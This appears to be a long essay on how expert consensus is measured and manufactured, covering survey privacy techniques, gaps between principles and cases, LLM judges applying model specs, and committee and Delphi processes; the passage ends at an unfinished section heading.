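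The list experiment is imprecise because only half the respondents see the extra item, and their answers to it are mixed with their answers to everything else. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with typical lists and 50 percent support, a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 directly. In the audit example, matching the direct question's standard error of 4 points would take about 2,270 experts, but the AGI survey's researchers had found 92 to invite. Running two lists, so that everyone sees the extra item once, halves the variance but only lowers the standard error to 20 points.

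A list experiment is less precise than a direct question, but it can still be worth using if direct answers are badly biased. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the break-even point at a bias of 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents and 3.9 points with 2,000. With 51 respondents, it would be about 28 points, so pressure would have to raise agreement from 70 to 98 percent before a list experiment could be expected to come closer to the truth.

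### Warner's randomized response

Warner (1965) proposed in *Randomized Response* using chance to hide respondents' views instead. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* describes the procedure. Each respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on one statement, such as "I support outside audits", and otherwise it lands on the opposite, "I do not support outside audits". The respondent says only whether the chosen statement is true of them. A "no" could come from an opponent who got the first statement or a supporter who got the second.

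If true support is π, the expected proportion of "yes" answers is pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π). Because the interviewer knows p, they can estimate π from y, the proportion who said yes in a survey of n people.

Estimated support = (y + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²]

The first part of the variance is the same as for a direct question, and the second is noise from the pointer. With 51 experts, 90 percent support and p = 0.75, the two parts are 0.0018 and 0.0147. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 13 points. The estimate would be 91 percent if 36 people said yes, and an impossible 107 percent if 40 did.

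A higher p reduces the noise but protects respondents less. At p = 0.5, respondents are fully protected because their answers contain no information. At p = 0.75, a quarter of the people who say no are real opponents, on average. At p = 0.9, the standard error falls to 7 points, but half of those who say no are opponents, so a cautious respondent might decline to take part.

With so few experts, randomized response is less accurate than a direct question even if opponents lie. Suppose 90 percent of experts support audits and the rest falsely say they do. The direct question gives 100 percent, 10 points too high. Randomized response, with p = 0.75 and everyone following the rules, has a standard error of 13 points. It would need about 480 experts to match the direct question's 4-point standard error.

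Respondents also have to understand the procedure and trust it. Some designs are less demanding, such as forced response, in which a die or similar device determines whether each person must say yes, say no or answer truthfully. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) illustrates it as one of four alternatives. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) nevertheless found surprisingly few applications in the half century after Warner's paper.

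### Do people answer differently when nobody can tell?

Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases from 92 papers. A positive number in the table means direct questions produced the higher figure.

| Topic | Experiments | Average difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14 | 7 to 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
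| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in an election | 10 | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to 9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to 4 |

People seem to answer differently on some topics, especially under governments that might punish them. The results on prejudice surprised the researchers, who had expected people to hide it. They concluded that either the lists had not given people enough privacy or people had told the truth when asked directly.

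Blair and colleagues point out that researchers often rely on intuition to decide that a topic is sensitive, and the prejudice results show that intuition can mislead. The same objection applies to anyone who dismisses 98 percent agreement among AI experts as social desirability bias. They would need to say whose approval the experts wanted, how that audience could have learned their answers, and what the experts stood to lose by disagreeing.

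However, the comparison doesn't prove that sensitivity bias is rare. The researchers had no independent record of the truth for most topics, and list experiments are so imprecise that they could usually rule out only average biases of 10 to 15 points or more. In 98 of the 264 cases, the sample was so small that a direct question had probably come closer to the truth. List experiments also don't remove bias that comes from respondents protecting their self-image, because respondents still know their own answers.

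In the 68 experiments where researchers expected exaggeration, direct questions gave figures 12 points higher on average than indirect ones. Subtracting 12 points from 98 percent would still leave 86 percent. Twelve points is probably too large a correction for an anonymous survey of AI experts, since nearly a third of those experiments concerned support for authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer can lead to prison. It may be too small for a public letter, because employees' names are public and their jobs may depend on signing.

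For a small field, comparing named and anonymous answers is a more practical test than a list experiment. If 51 experts were split at random between the two conditions and about 90 percent agreed, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 16 points or more would stand out clearly from chance. A list experiment with the same experts would need a gap of about 55 points.

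## How agreement changes when a principle meets a case

An expert can endorse a principle privately, sincerely and in the sense its drafter meant, and still reject what it implies for a particular case. Political scientists studied this gap long before anyone wrote principles for AI. In the 1950s, many theorists held that a democracy needs nearly all its citizens to agree on the fundamentals. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) pointed out that nobody had said precisely what those fundamentals were or how much agreement was needed, and they tested the theory on voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

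### Five principles and ten applications

The researchers randomly sampled one percent of the registered voters in each city. Interviewers asked them whether they agreed with five general statements: that democracy is the best form of government, that majority vote should decide who holds public office, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions, and that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support for their opinions. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each statement.

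The interviewers also asked about ten applications. The researchers had worked out in advance which answer the general statements implied for each one.

| Statement | Implied answer | Where a majority gave the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects | disagree | both cities |
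| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | disagree | neither |
| The people should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | disagree | both cities |
| A body like the American Medical Association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | agree | both cities |
| People may make speeches against churches and religion | agree | neither |
| People may make speeches for government ownership of railroads and big industries | agree | neither |
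| Communists may make speeches for communism | agree | Tallahassee |
| Black people should not run for mayor | disagree | neither |
| Communists should not run for mayor | disagree | both cities |

None of the ten got the same answer from 90 percent of voters in either city. On six of them, both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

Many voters must have endorsed a principle but rejected what it implied in a specific case. At least 94.7 percent agreed that majority vote should decide who holds office, yet more than 50 percent would have kept a legally elected Communist mayor out of office. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44.7 percent held both views.

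Prothro and Grigg reasoned that because the United States is a democracy whose voters agree on democratic principles only in the abstract, a democracy doesn't need agreement on how to apply them. They left open whether it needs agreement on the principles themselves. They had expected to find a smaller group, the "carriers of the creed", who agreed on both the principles and their applications. Highly educated voters came closest, but even they reached 90 percent agreement on only three of the ten applications in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee.

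Two university cities can't represent a whole country, but choosing them probably made the test easier for the theorists. The sample had more educated people than usual, and registration excluded those with no interest in voting.

### Did the applications follow from the principles?

Prothro and Grigg thought the logic was "virtually self-evident". On the statement about taxpayers, they reasoned that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that people who pay no tax are citizens, so those people should have a vote on tax-funded projects.

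Yet hardly anyone accepts the first premise without exceptions. Children are citizens but can't vote, and citizens who live in Detroit can't vote in an Ann Arbor referendum. Anyone who endorsed the principle must have taken some exceptions for granted, and people who wanted to restrict the vote to taxpayers were adding one more. The researchers acknowledged that such restrictions were common and might be good policy, but said they were still inconsistent with the "unqualified" principle. The restriction does contradict the principle as worded, but the voters contradicted themselves only if they also understood the principle as unqualified.

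Some of the other derivations are looser. The researchers based the right of Black people to run for mayor on the minority's freedom to seek support for its opinions, but the principle of equal influence would have been a better basis, because being Black is not an opinion. A Communist who couldn't run for mayor could still seek support for his opinions through speeches and leaflets. The statement about doctors may even conflict with a principle it was meant to apply, because a bloc vote could give doctors more than an equal chance to influence policy.

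The strictest test uses only the applications that follow most directly from the principles. If a city lets the majority elect a mayor but keeps the winner out of office, the majority hasn't really chosen the mayor. Majorities in both cities would still have barred an elected Communist from office, so errors in deriving the applications from the principles can't explain the whole drop in support.

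A second principle might explain some of the rest. Someone could want majority rule and also believe that democracies should protect themselves from people who would abolish it, though a Communist mayor of Tallahassee would have had trouble doing so alone. Some people supported free speech in general but denied it to Communists, and Prothro and Grigg inferred that they were reacting to communism and not to free speech. But that reaction could have been hostility or a considered view about self-defence, and no survey question distinguished the two.

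The voters may also have read the statements differently from one another. *Procedural Norms and Tolerance* (1976) points out that organising doctors into a voting bloc can sound like a group pursuing its common interests, which democracy permits, or like someone manipulating individuals. Prothro and Grigg conceded that varying interpretations "undoubtedly influenced the results", but replied that their trial interviews had shown the wording to have a common meaning, even though it touched on different attitudes. They added that opinions varied systematically between groups, not at random. This second point is weak because education might affect how people read a sentence as well as what they think of it, in which case differences in reading would also be systematic.

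Acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with statements, could also have widened the gap. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five general statements but to only four of the ten applications, so acquiescence would have raised support for the principles and lowered it for most of the applications. It can't explain why majorities in both cities disagreed with the statement about doctors.

Answers about cases do not reliably predict behaviour either. In Tallahassee, 42 percent of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had run a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to stop the campaign. Prothro and Grigg concluded that democracy may depend more on habit, and on the apathy of people with undemocratic opinions, than on conscious agreement.

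### Are people who know more about politics more consistent?

AI experts have more in common with people who spend much of their time on politics than with ordinary voters. *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (McClosky, 1964) compared these two groups, using questionnaires from 3,020 delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions and 1,484 members of the public.

According to *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, a set of lecture slides on this research, the public and the delegates both overwhelmingly supported the abstract principles but gave much less support to specific applications. The delegates, who were politically active, were more consistent but far from unanimous. For example, 57.6 percent of the public and 74.4 percent of the delegates disagreed with the statement "I don't mind a politician's methods if he gets the right things done." Disagreeing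 showed respect for democratic procedure. Expertise may therefore narrow the gap between principle and application without closing it.

McClosky concluded that the politically active were the main guardians of the democratic creed. In *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1979), Femia objected that this research had become conventional wisdom with very little criticism, and that it made wider popular participation look dangerous. He argued that the researchers had constructed both questionnaires carelessly and tied them arbitrarily to a narrow, ahistorical conception of democracy.

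This criticism weakens McClosky's conclusion about elites more than the finding that agreement broke down. Prothro and Grigg had noted that voters reached no consensus for or against their ten statements, so marking the answers differently would not produce agreement. But a researcher has to know which answers are democratic to say that one group is more democratic than another. If Femia is right about the conception of democracy behind the marking, delegates may have scored well partly because they shared that conception with the researchers.

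*Procedural Norms and Tolerance* identifies a different problem with the earlier studies. They didn't adequately measure both people's views of the general rule and their views of the group or issue in the example. Without both, nobody can tell whether a person who would silence a Communist has abandoned a belief in free speech or never held it. The paper used a 1971 survey that asked whether people should be free to petition and demonstrate, and what they thought of causes and groups such as open housing, legal marijuana and radical students. Someone who dislikes marijuana and would let neighbours demonstrate against pollution but not for marijuana is probably applying the rule selectively. Someone who would forbid both demonstrations has little commitment to the rule.

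Researchers can also point out the contradiction and see how people respond. *Procedural Norms and Tolerance* cites a 1965 study by the sociologist Frank Westie, in which people who noticed a conflict between their liberal principles and an illiberal opinion about a case most often changed the opinion. This suggests that many had not connected the two, since someone who had deliberately made an exception would presumably have defended it. They may also have changed the opinion to avoid looking inconsistent in front of an interviewer.

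### Racial equality in principle and in policy

Later researchers found a similar pattern in attitudes to race. *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality*, a critical review, takes its name from the finding that white Americans accept equality as an ideal but reject interventions designed to achieve it. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* reports the pattern in South Africa too, where a telephone survey of 1,917 white and Black people found that white respondents resisted policies of redress.

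The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes* measures support for diversity in principle and support for diversity policies on scales with the same minimum and maximum, and compares the scores. The shared range makes them easy to subtract, but a 4 on one scale doesn't necessarily mean the same as a 4 on the other. The same respondents would probably show a small gap if the policy were free mentoring and a large one if it were a hiring quota.

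Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. Some suspect that people profess equality because it is respectable and reveal their real views when asked about a policy. Some survey results fit this explanation. *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health* reports that 70 percent of white Americans would support special tax breaks for businesses that locate "in poor and high unemployment areas", but only 43 percent would support them for "largely black areas". An objection to tax breaks, or to government intervention in general, should have lowered both figures equally.

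But the two questions differ in more than race. The first mentions poverty and unemployment, while the second gives no reason why the area needs help. A respondent who thinks aid should depend on need and never on race could honestly say yes to the first and no to the second. A better comparison would ask one group of respondents about a largely Black area and another group about an equally poor, largely white area.

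Some experimental evidence suggests that other values matter. *Primes and Consequences*, a review of research on meritocracy, describes an experiment in which people received a moderate or a strong reminder of meritocratic ideas. The strong reminder made them less opposed to affirmative action for candidates who were equally qualified or met a minimum standard, but more opposed to preference regardless of qualifications. If people used meritocracy only as a cover for opposing equality, we would expect the reminder to increase opposition to all three policies.

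People's factual beliefs also affect which policies they support. *If you rise, I fall* found that members of advantaged groups tend to believe that policies promoting equality will harm them, even when the policies would not. In *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans*, white people who attributed racial inequality to a lack of motivation were less supportive of policies to reduce it. Someone who holds that belief may think the policies address the wrong cause. But the belief could come from prejudice, which would make factual disagreement hard to distinguish from insincerity.

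### Why support drops

A person may support a specific measure less than the principle behind it for at least three reasons: they are inconsistent, another principle outweighs the one they endorsed, or they doubt the measure would serve that principle. For example, three AI experts might all strongly agree that companies should commission outside audits but oppose a bill that would require them.

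Maya works for a company that the bill covers, and would support the same bill if it applied only to a competitor. Unless she can point to a relevant difference between the companies, she is being inconsistent.

Tomas worries that auditors with full access to a model could leak it. He still wants audits, but he gives more weight to security than the bill's sponsors do. He would support the bill if auditors had to work on the company's premises.

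Leila doesn't share that worry. She thinks auditors don't yet know how to find the most dangerous capabilities, so a clean report would reassure people for no good reason. Evidence that the tests worked would change her mind.

In a survey, all three would count as supporters of audits and opponents of the bill. But a legislator would need to press Maya to explain herself, change the terms of access for Tomas, and find out for Leila how well the tests work. Anyone who concludes from a fall in support from 98 to 60 percent that the experts never meant their endorsement is treating them all like Maya.

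In the 2024 survey, some real experts raised the same doubts as Leila in their comments on audits. Experts who disagree about whether future AI will be a controllable tool would probably also disagree about which safeguards are necessary, even if they ranked every principle in the same order.

### When AI principles conflict

Principles on the same list can conflict. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that principles such as fairness and privacy are too general to guide action by themselves, for much the same reasons Mittelstadt gave. They wanted researchers and policymakers to state the tensions between principles openly, for example between using data to improve services and respecting people's privacy, or between making more accurate predictions and treating people fairly and equally.

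Suppose a hospital has endorsed both privacy and better care. It wants to train a diagnostic system on old patient records, but it can't trace many of the patients to ask for consent. It could justify using the records by citing better care, or withholding them by citing privacy, so two hospitals that endorsed the same principles could make opposite decisions and both believe they had followed them. The principles give almost no guidance until someone says how much improvement in diagnosis would justify using records without consent, and what protection the patients would get in return.

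Stating a tension doesn't settle it, and some tensions go away when people look at the details. The hospital might find that it can train an equally good system using only the records of patients who consented. Even then, asking whether the principles conflict in this case would have taught the hospital more than endorsing them again.

McClosky made a similar point about democratic ideals, writing that none of them can be enforced absolutely "without infringing other elements". A person who endorses several principles has therefore accepted that some must sometimes yield to others, but the endorsement doesn't show which ones.

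### Language models that apply the same document

AI companies now have a practical reason to care about conflicts between principles, because they use written principles to train their models. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing work by Buyl and colleagues, notes that when principles conflict or don't settle a question, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to use considerable discretion.

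Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for these conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson.

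Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

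The twelve models were not all trained on the same principles, so these totals partly reflect differences between companies. OpenAI trained five of the models to follow its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Three judge models (Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked each of these five models' responses against the whole document. A response failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

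| Result for OpenAI's five models | 1,000 random scenarios | 1,000 scenarios on which the five strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All five responses passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The second row is unsurprising because five very different responses are more likely to include a bad one. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the last row, which shows that cases where no response complied were almost five times as common. If a document is clear and consistent, a wider range of responses should make it more likely that at least one complies. When the researchers read such cases, they found conflicting provisions. One tells models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict risky information, so a model could break one rule by answering a question and another by refusing.

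Some of these failures may still have been due to the models, because even clear rules can be hard to follow. The failure rate also depends heavily on how one combines the judges' verdicts. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five responses failed 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 percent of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

Models could also pass while behaving differently. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges found every response compliant. The document did not specify how helpful a refusal should be.

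### How far the judges agreed

The judges gave different verdicts when given the same document, request and response. Of 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 percent of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4 percent, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8 percent.

Those rates overstate how much the judges agree, because judges who flagged responses at random would also agree quite often. Zhang and colleagues therefore report Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

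Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The pairs of judges agreed on 72.25 percent of responses on average. Judges flagged about 40 percent of responses overall, so two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time. Kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved, is (0.7225 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.42.

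The researchers checked examples and found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the document rather than carelessness. In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. Two other models judged the response. o3 passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories was not factually accurate. The two judges disagreed about what being factual requires.

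In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge, Gemini, approved of the refusal, citing a provision that lets a model politely push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Another judge, Claude, objected to it, citing a provision that lets users transform their own material. The document didn't specify which provision should prevail.

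No judge was always the strictest. In a third case, about how banks assess loans, Claude passed a response that o3 failed because it didn't warn the user to consult a financial adviser. A company would therefore have to clarify the provisions, since adjusting for one judge's severity wouldn't fix the problem.

### From models to experts

These results show that readers with the full text can reach opposite verdicts and support both with passages from it. They also show which passages a drafter should look at again. A one-sentence principle probably leaves even more room for disagreement than a detailed document does.

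These figures don't show how often AI experts would disagree. The researchers generated requests to create conflicts, so the figures are weak evidence of how often even models disagree in everyday cases. A model's verdict may also depend as much on habits from its own company's training as on the document's wording. Human experts might disagree less, since they could ask the drafters what they meant, discuss the case with one another, or recall why a provision was there. But their employers, reputations and political views might make them disagree more.

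Agreement between models is no more reliable as a guide. When o3 and Gemini gave the same verdict, the text may have been clear, or the two models may have learned similar assumptions from similar training data. To find out whether experts agree, researchers would need to give them the same document and a sample of the same responses, and ask them to judge each response before seeing anyone else's verdict.

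Even then, the cases would have to cover what the experts care about. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing collections of comments about AI. In one, people described in general terms what values AI should follow, and often mentioned fairness, safety and tone. In the other, people explained why they preferred one response to another, and mostly wrote about whether the response was direct, correct and helpful.

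The comments came from separate datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that individuals abandon their principles when they judge specific cases. A simpler explanation, according to Bell and colleagues, is that people rarely mention a principle when a model already follows it. Someone who cares deeply about safety has no reason to bring it up when choosing between two harmless answers to a cooking question. A survey of only such cases would miss that concern, although a direct question about principles would have found it.

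## How expert committees come to speak with one voice

In the surveys above, each expert gave a separate answer, so a reader could count how many disagreed. A committee usually issues a single text, and members who dislike part of it often let it be published under their names anyway. John Beatty, a philosopher of science at the University of British Columbia, studied one such committee in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). The US National Academy of Sciences had asked the committee, mostly geneticists, to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. It reported in 1956, at the height of public worry about fallout from atomic tests.

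### Nine estimates, of which six appeared

Warren Weaver, the mathematician who chaired the panel, asked its geneticists to estimate the harm separately. Each had to work out how many mutant genes the U.S. population would pass on to the next generation if everyone received 10 roentgens (an older unit of radiation exposure) to the reproductive organs.

In its summary in the journal *Science*, the panel described six answers, with best estimates all within a factor of two of 5 million. Each geneticist thought the true number could be about ten times lower or higher, so the range ran from roughly 500,000 to 50 million. The panel showed readers that the experts were unsure by printing this range and adding that some geneticists didn't find the calculation very meaningful.

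Readers didn't learn that nine geneticists had sent in estimates. According to Calabrese (2017), in *LNTgate*, panel member James Crow collated the nine reports and left out the three with the lowest estimates. Crow had warned Weaver that the limits were "so wide" that readers would have no confidence in them. Calabrese puts the full spread of estimates at 750-fold, compared with the published 100-fold, and writes that the panel voted not to share the individual findings.

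Calabrese is a partisan critic. He has campaigned for years against the panel's recommended model, in which genetic harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, and he calls the omission scientific misconduct. The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his other research on doses and their effects. His rejoinder on the blog Atomic Insights, *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine's "final" answer*, shows that the journal saw many of his examples as problems of scientific quality, not integrity. Whether or not it was misconduct, leaving out the three lowest estimates made the panel look more united and the danger look somewhat greater.

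The members also disagreed about method. *Of Epistemes and Insects* cites Crow's later recollection that the main dispute was over measuring harm by its effect on Darwinian fitness, roughly how many descendants people leave. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes mutations, saw the difficulty but knew no other way to estimate the total harm far into the future. The members settled on a text that used the fitness argument alongside others.

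In the same year, two prominent geneticists, apparently Muller and James Neel, quarrelled over how to apply results from fruit flies to people. *Performing Anger* describes a hastily called meeting at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ended the dispute without changing either man's views much. Muller and Neel are both listed as panel members.

### Why the geneticists wanted one voice

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller draws on Beatty's study to give two reasons why the geneticists presented a united front. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

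The first motive makes most sense for a field with few past successes. In passages quoted in Overcoming Bias's *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty notes that experts who disagree can still point to past successes on questions the public cares about. Experts without such successes may have to play down their disagreements to win people's confidence. The geneticists had few to cite in 1956, because hardly anyone had direct evidence about how radiation affects human heredity.

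Panel members may also have had money in mind. Weaver worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, and in February 1956 he told the panel that he would fight there for substantial support for genetics if they ended up with "a real case for it". Calabrese and Giordano (2022) quote this remark in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* to explain why members later kept quiet about errors in the report, but admit that the explanation is speculative.

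The errors were in a popular version, which went to every public library in the country. An editor from *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver approved it hurriedly so it could appear on the same day as a British report on radiation. In letters in February 1960, four panel members, including Muller, complained that the panel had never approved this version. It said that mutations with observable effects "are believed to be universally harmful", whereas the technical summary said that "practically all" were harmful. Muller called the change an "unpardonable overstatement" and wrote that he wouldn't stay on a committee that risked publishing such things under its members' names.

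The letters show that even a joint position may not be the group's own. The popular version's most famous claim, that any dose of radiation can cause mutations, also appears in the technical summary, so the letters don't show that the panel rejected it.

### Joint acceptance

A group jointly accepts a claim when its members agree to let it stand as the group's position. They must then endorse it in the group's work and defend it when they represent the group, but they need not believe it. Miller takes this account from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who noticed that two committees with the same members can have different views. If the members adopt a position as one committee, the other committee still has no position.

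Another philosopher, K. Brad Wray, calls such positions a kind of acceptance rather than belief. People can decide to accept a claim because it serves a purpose, but they can't decide to believe it. Acceptance is often harmless. In the eighteenth century, some scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and others just found the idea useful, but all of them could use it in their calculations and work together.

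Joint acceptance misleads people when they take it to show what each member believes. Voters know that ministers have to defend the government's budget, so few conclude that every minister likes it. Readers of a scientific report are more likely to assume that each author believes every sentence.

Some committees ask even less of their members. Beatty (2018) points out in *Consensus* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has consensus when nobody openly objects. A member might stay silent because they agree, because they don't care, or because they have already used up their colleagues' patience on another paragraph.

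A committee can adopt a joint position and still tell readers who disagreed. In 1988, 33 physicians, ethicists and economists from ten countries met in Appleton, Wisconsin, to write guidelines on when doctors may stop treatment. Benjamin reports in *The Value of Consensus* that the group endorsed the guidelines as a whole and called them "The Appleton Consensus", despite minority dissents on two matters of detail.

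### How a Delphi study produces agreement

In a meeting, senior or confident people can dominate. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping panellists apart and anonymous. In a conventional Delphi study, panellists rate a list of statements, and the organisers send back a summary of the ratings, often with comments. Everyone then rates the statements again, usually for two or three rounds. The organisers choose a threshold for consensus, often between 70 and 80 percent agreement. Statements that reach it go into the final text, and the organisers reword or drop the rest. (The Policy Delphi, which a later section covers, uses rounds to map disagreements instead.)

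Suppose 50 people rate a statement and 35 of them (70 percent) agree, but the threshold is 75 percent. The statement could pass in the next round in at least three ways.

| What happens between rounds | Agree | Panel | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dissenters find the other side's reasons convincing | 39 | 50 | 78% |
| Four dissenters see that they are outnumbered and give in | 39 | 50 | 78% |
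| Five dissenters stop answering, and nobody changes their mind | 35 | 45 | 78% |

The published figure is the same each time. Dropping statements, as in the Asilomar vote, also raises the average for those that remain.

Experiments suggest that conformity is a real danger. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén reviews this research and notes that conformity is by far the strongest when the majority is unanimous and drops sharply if anyone dissents. Anonymity reduced conformity but did not eliminate it when Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's task with people who answered privately.

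A forecasting experiment that Gene Rowe and George Wright published in 1996 came closer to a real Delphi study. People who saw other panellists' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only a summary figure, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. So some of the changes panellists make in an ordinary Delphi study are probably responses to the numbers alone.

Moving towards the majority can be sensible, because someone who finds that 40 of 50 competent colleagues disagree with them has probably missed something. But once people have adjusted to one another, their answers no longer count as 50 separate judgements. This is one reason some scholars prefer to combine opinions that people formed on their own. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes the evidence on group discussion as mixed. Jürgen Habermas cites studies in which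 critical discussion led groups to the truth, while Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon cite others in which it made them more extreme.

Delphi organisers can be more informative without settling that dispute. They could publish the first-round ratings, which panellists gave before seeing anyone else's, and report how the people who later dropped out had answered. In the example above, readers would then know whether the third row applied.

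### Panel stacking

The choice of panellists can matter more than anything that happens between rounds. In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024) examined an influential Delphi statement of COVID-19 recommendations. They found that many panellists, including at least 35 percent of the core panel, had advocated eliminating the virus ("Zero-COVID") and were leading members of what Kepp and colleagues call aggressive advocacy groups. With rare exceptions, the published statement did not disclose this.

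If 35 members of a 100-person panel will support a statement whatever the others write, the statement needs 40 votes from the remaining 65 panellists to reach a 75 percent threshold. That is 62 percent of them, compared with 75 percent on a panel without a committed bloc. The bloc can't reach the threshold alone, but it can turn a fairly divided group into a consensus. If its members also write the first list of statements, they may have more influence through the list than through their votes.

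The 35 percent figure doesn't show that the recommendations were wrong, or even that advocacy caused the agreement. People who study a disease and conclude that governments should eliminate it will naturally say so in public. A panel that excluded all of them would be biased too, and might lose some of its best-informed members. Kepp and colleagues ask for disclosure and a rigorous review of the evidence. Both would help no matter which side had packed the panel.

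The same test applies to the 66 critics. The last author, John Ioannidis of Stanford University, had questioned since March 2020 whether there was enough evidence to justify long lockdowns. Readers should know this for the same reason they should know about the panel's support for elimination.

The 2023 AGI survey did much better on disclosure, since it reported where its respondents worked and how they were picked. But readers still can't tell from this what a different 51 people would have answered.

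### When is a consensus evidence of truth?

A consensus on a factual question is good evidence if the experts agree because they know the answer. Miller would therefore ask whether knowledge best explains the agreement, and rule out three other explanations. The experts may have been right by luck, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. They may share a bias or have misleading evidence. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth, as Miller thinks the 1956 panel did.

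On Miller's account, knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts when three conditions hold together: the experts use the same evidential standards and basic concepts ("social calibration"), several kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. The table shows roughly how they apply to the geneticists and to the 2023 survey statement on third-party audits.

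| Condition | Genetics panel, 1956 | Statement on audits, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards and concepts | members disputed how to measure genetic harm | the statement left open what kind of audit it meant |
| Varied evidence | fruit flies, mice and a little human data | the researchers didn't ask for evidence |
| Social diversity | mostly geneticists, with a shared interest in the standing of their field | lab staff, academics and civil society, partly from one network |

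The audit statement does poorly in the first two rows, but its respondents were not trying to establish a fact. Most were probably judging that audits would be worthwhile, a judgement that combines predictions with values.

Philosophers disagree about the third condition. Miller imagines that every study of passive smoking finds no link to lung cancer, and that the studies use a variety of methods even though tobacco companies funded them all. The evidence looks varied, but one would want to hear from scientists with other funders. Jacob Stegenga thinks stricter methods for assessing evidence can guard against this kind of bias, and that too much diversity makes it harder to constrain how people interpret the evidence. His approach suits specialists who can check the methods, while other people may have to consider who funded the studies.

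Solomon is sceptical of deliberately building consensus. In Miller's summary, Solomon grants that consensus conferences help to spread medical advice and give it public legitimacy, but argues that they neither speed up discovery nor guarantee their conclusions. Solomon's main example is the US National Institutes of Health, which ran such conferences from 1977 to 2013. Panels listened to specialists for a couple of days and then wrote a statement on a treatment or test. Solomon found that the panels often met after the specialists had mostly made up their minds, so the conferences mainly publicised an existing consensus.

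### Why a few dissenters can make a consensus more credible

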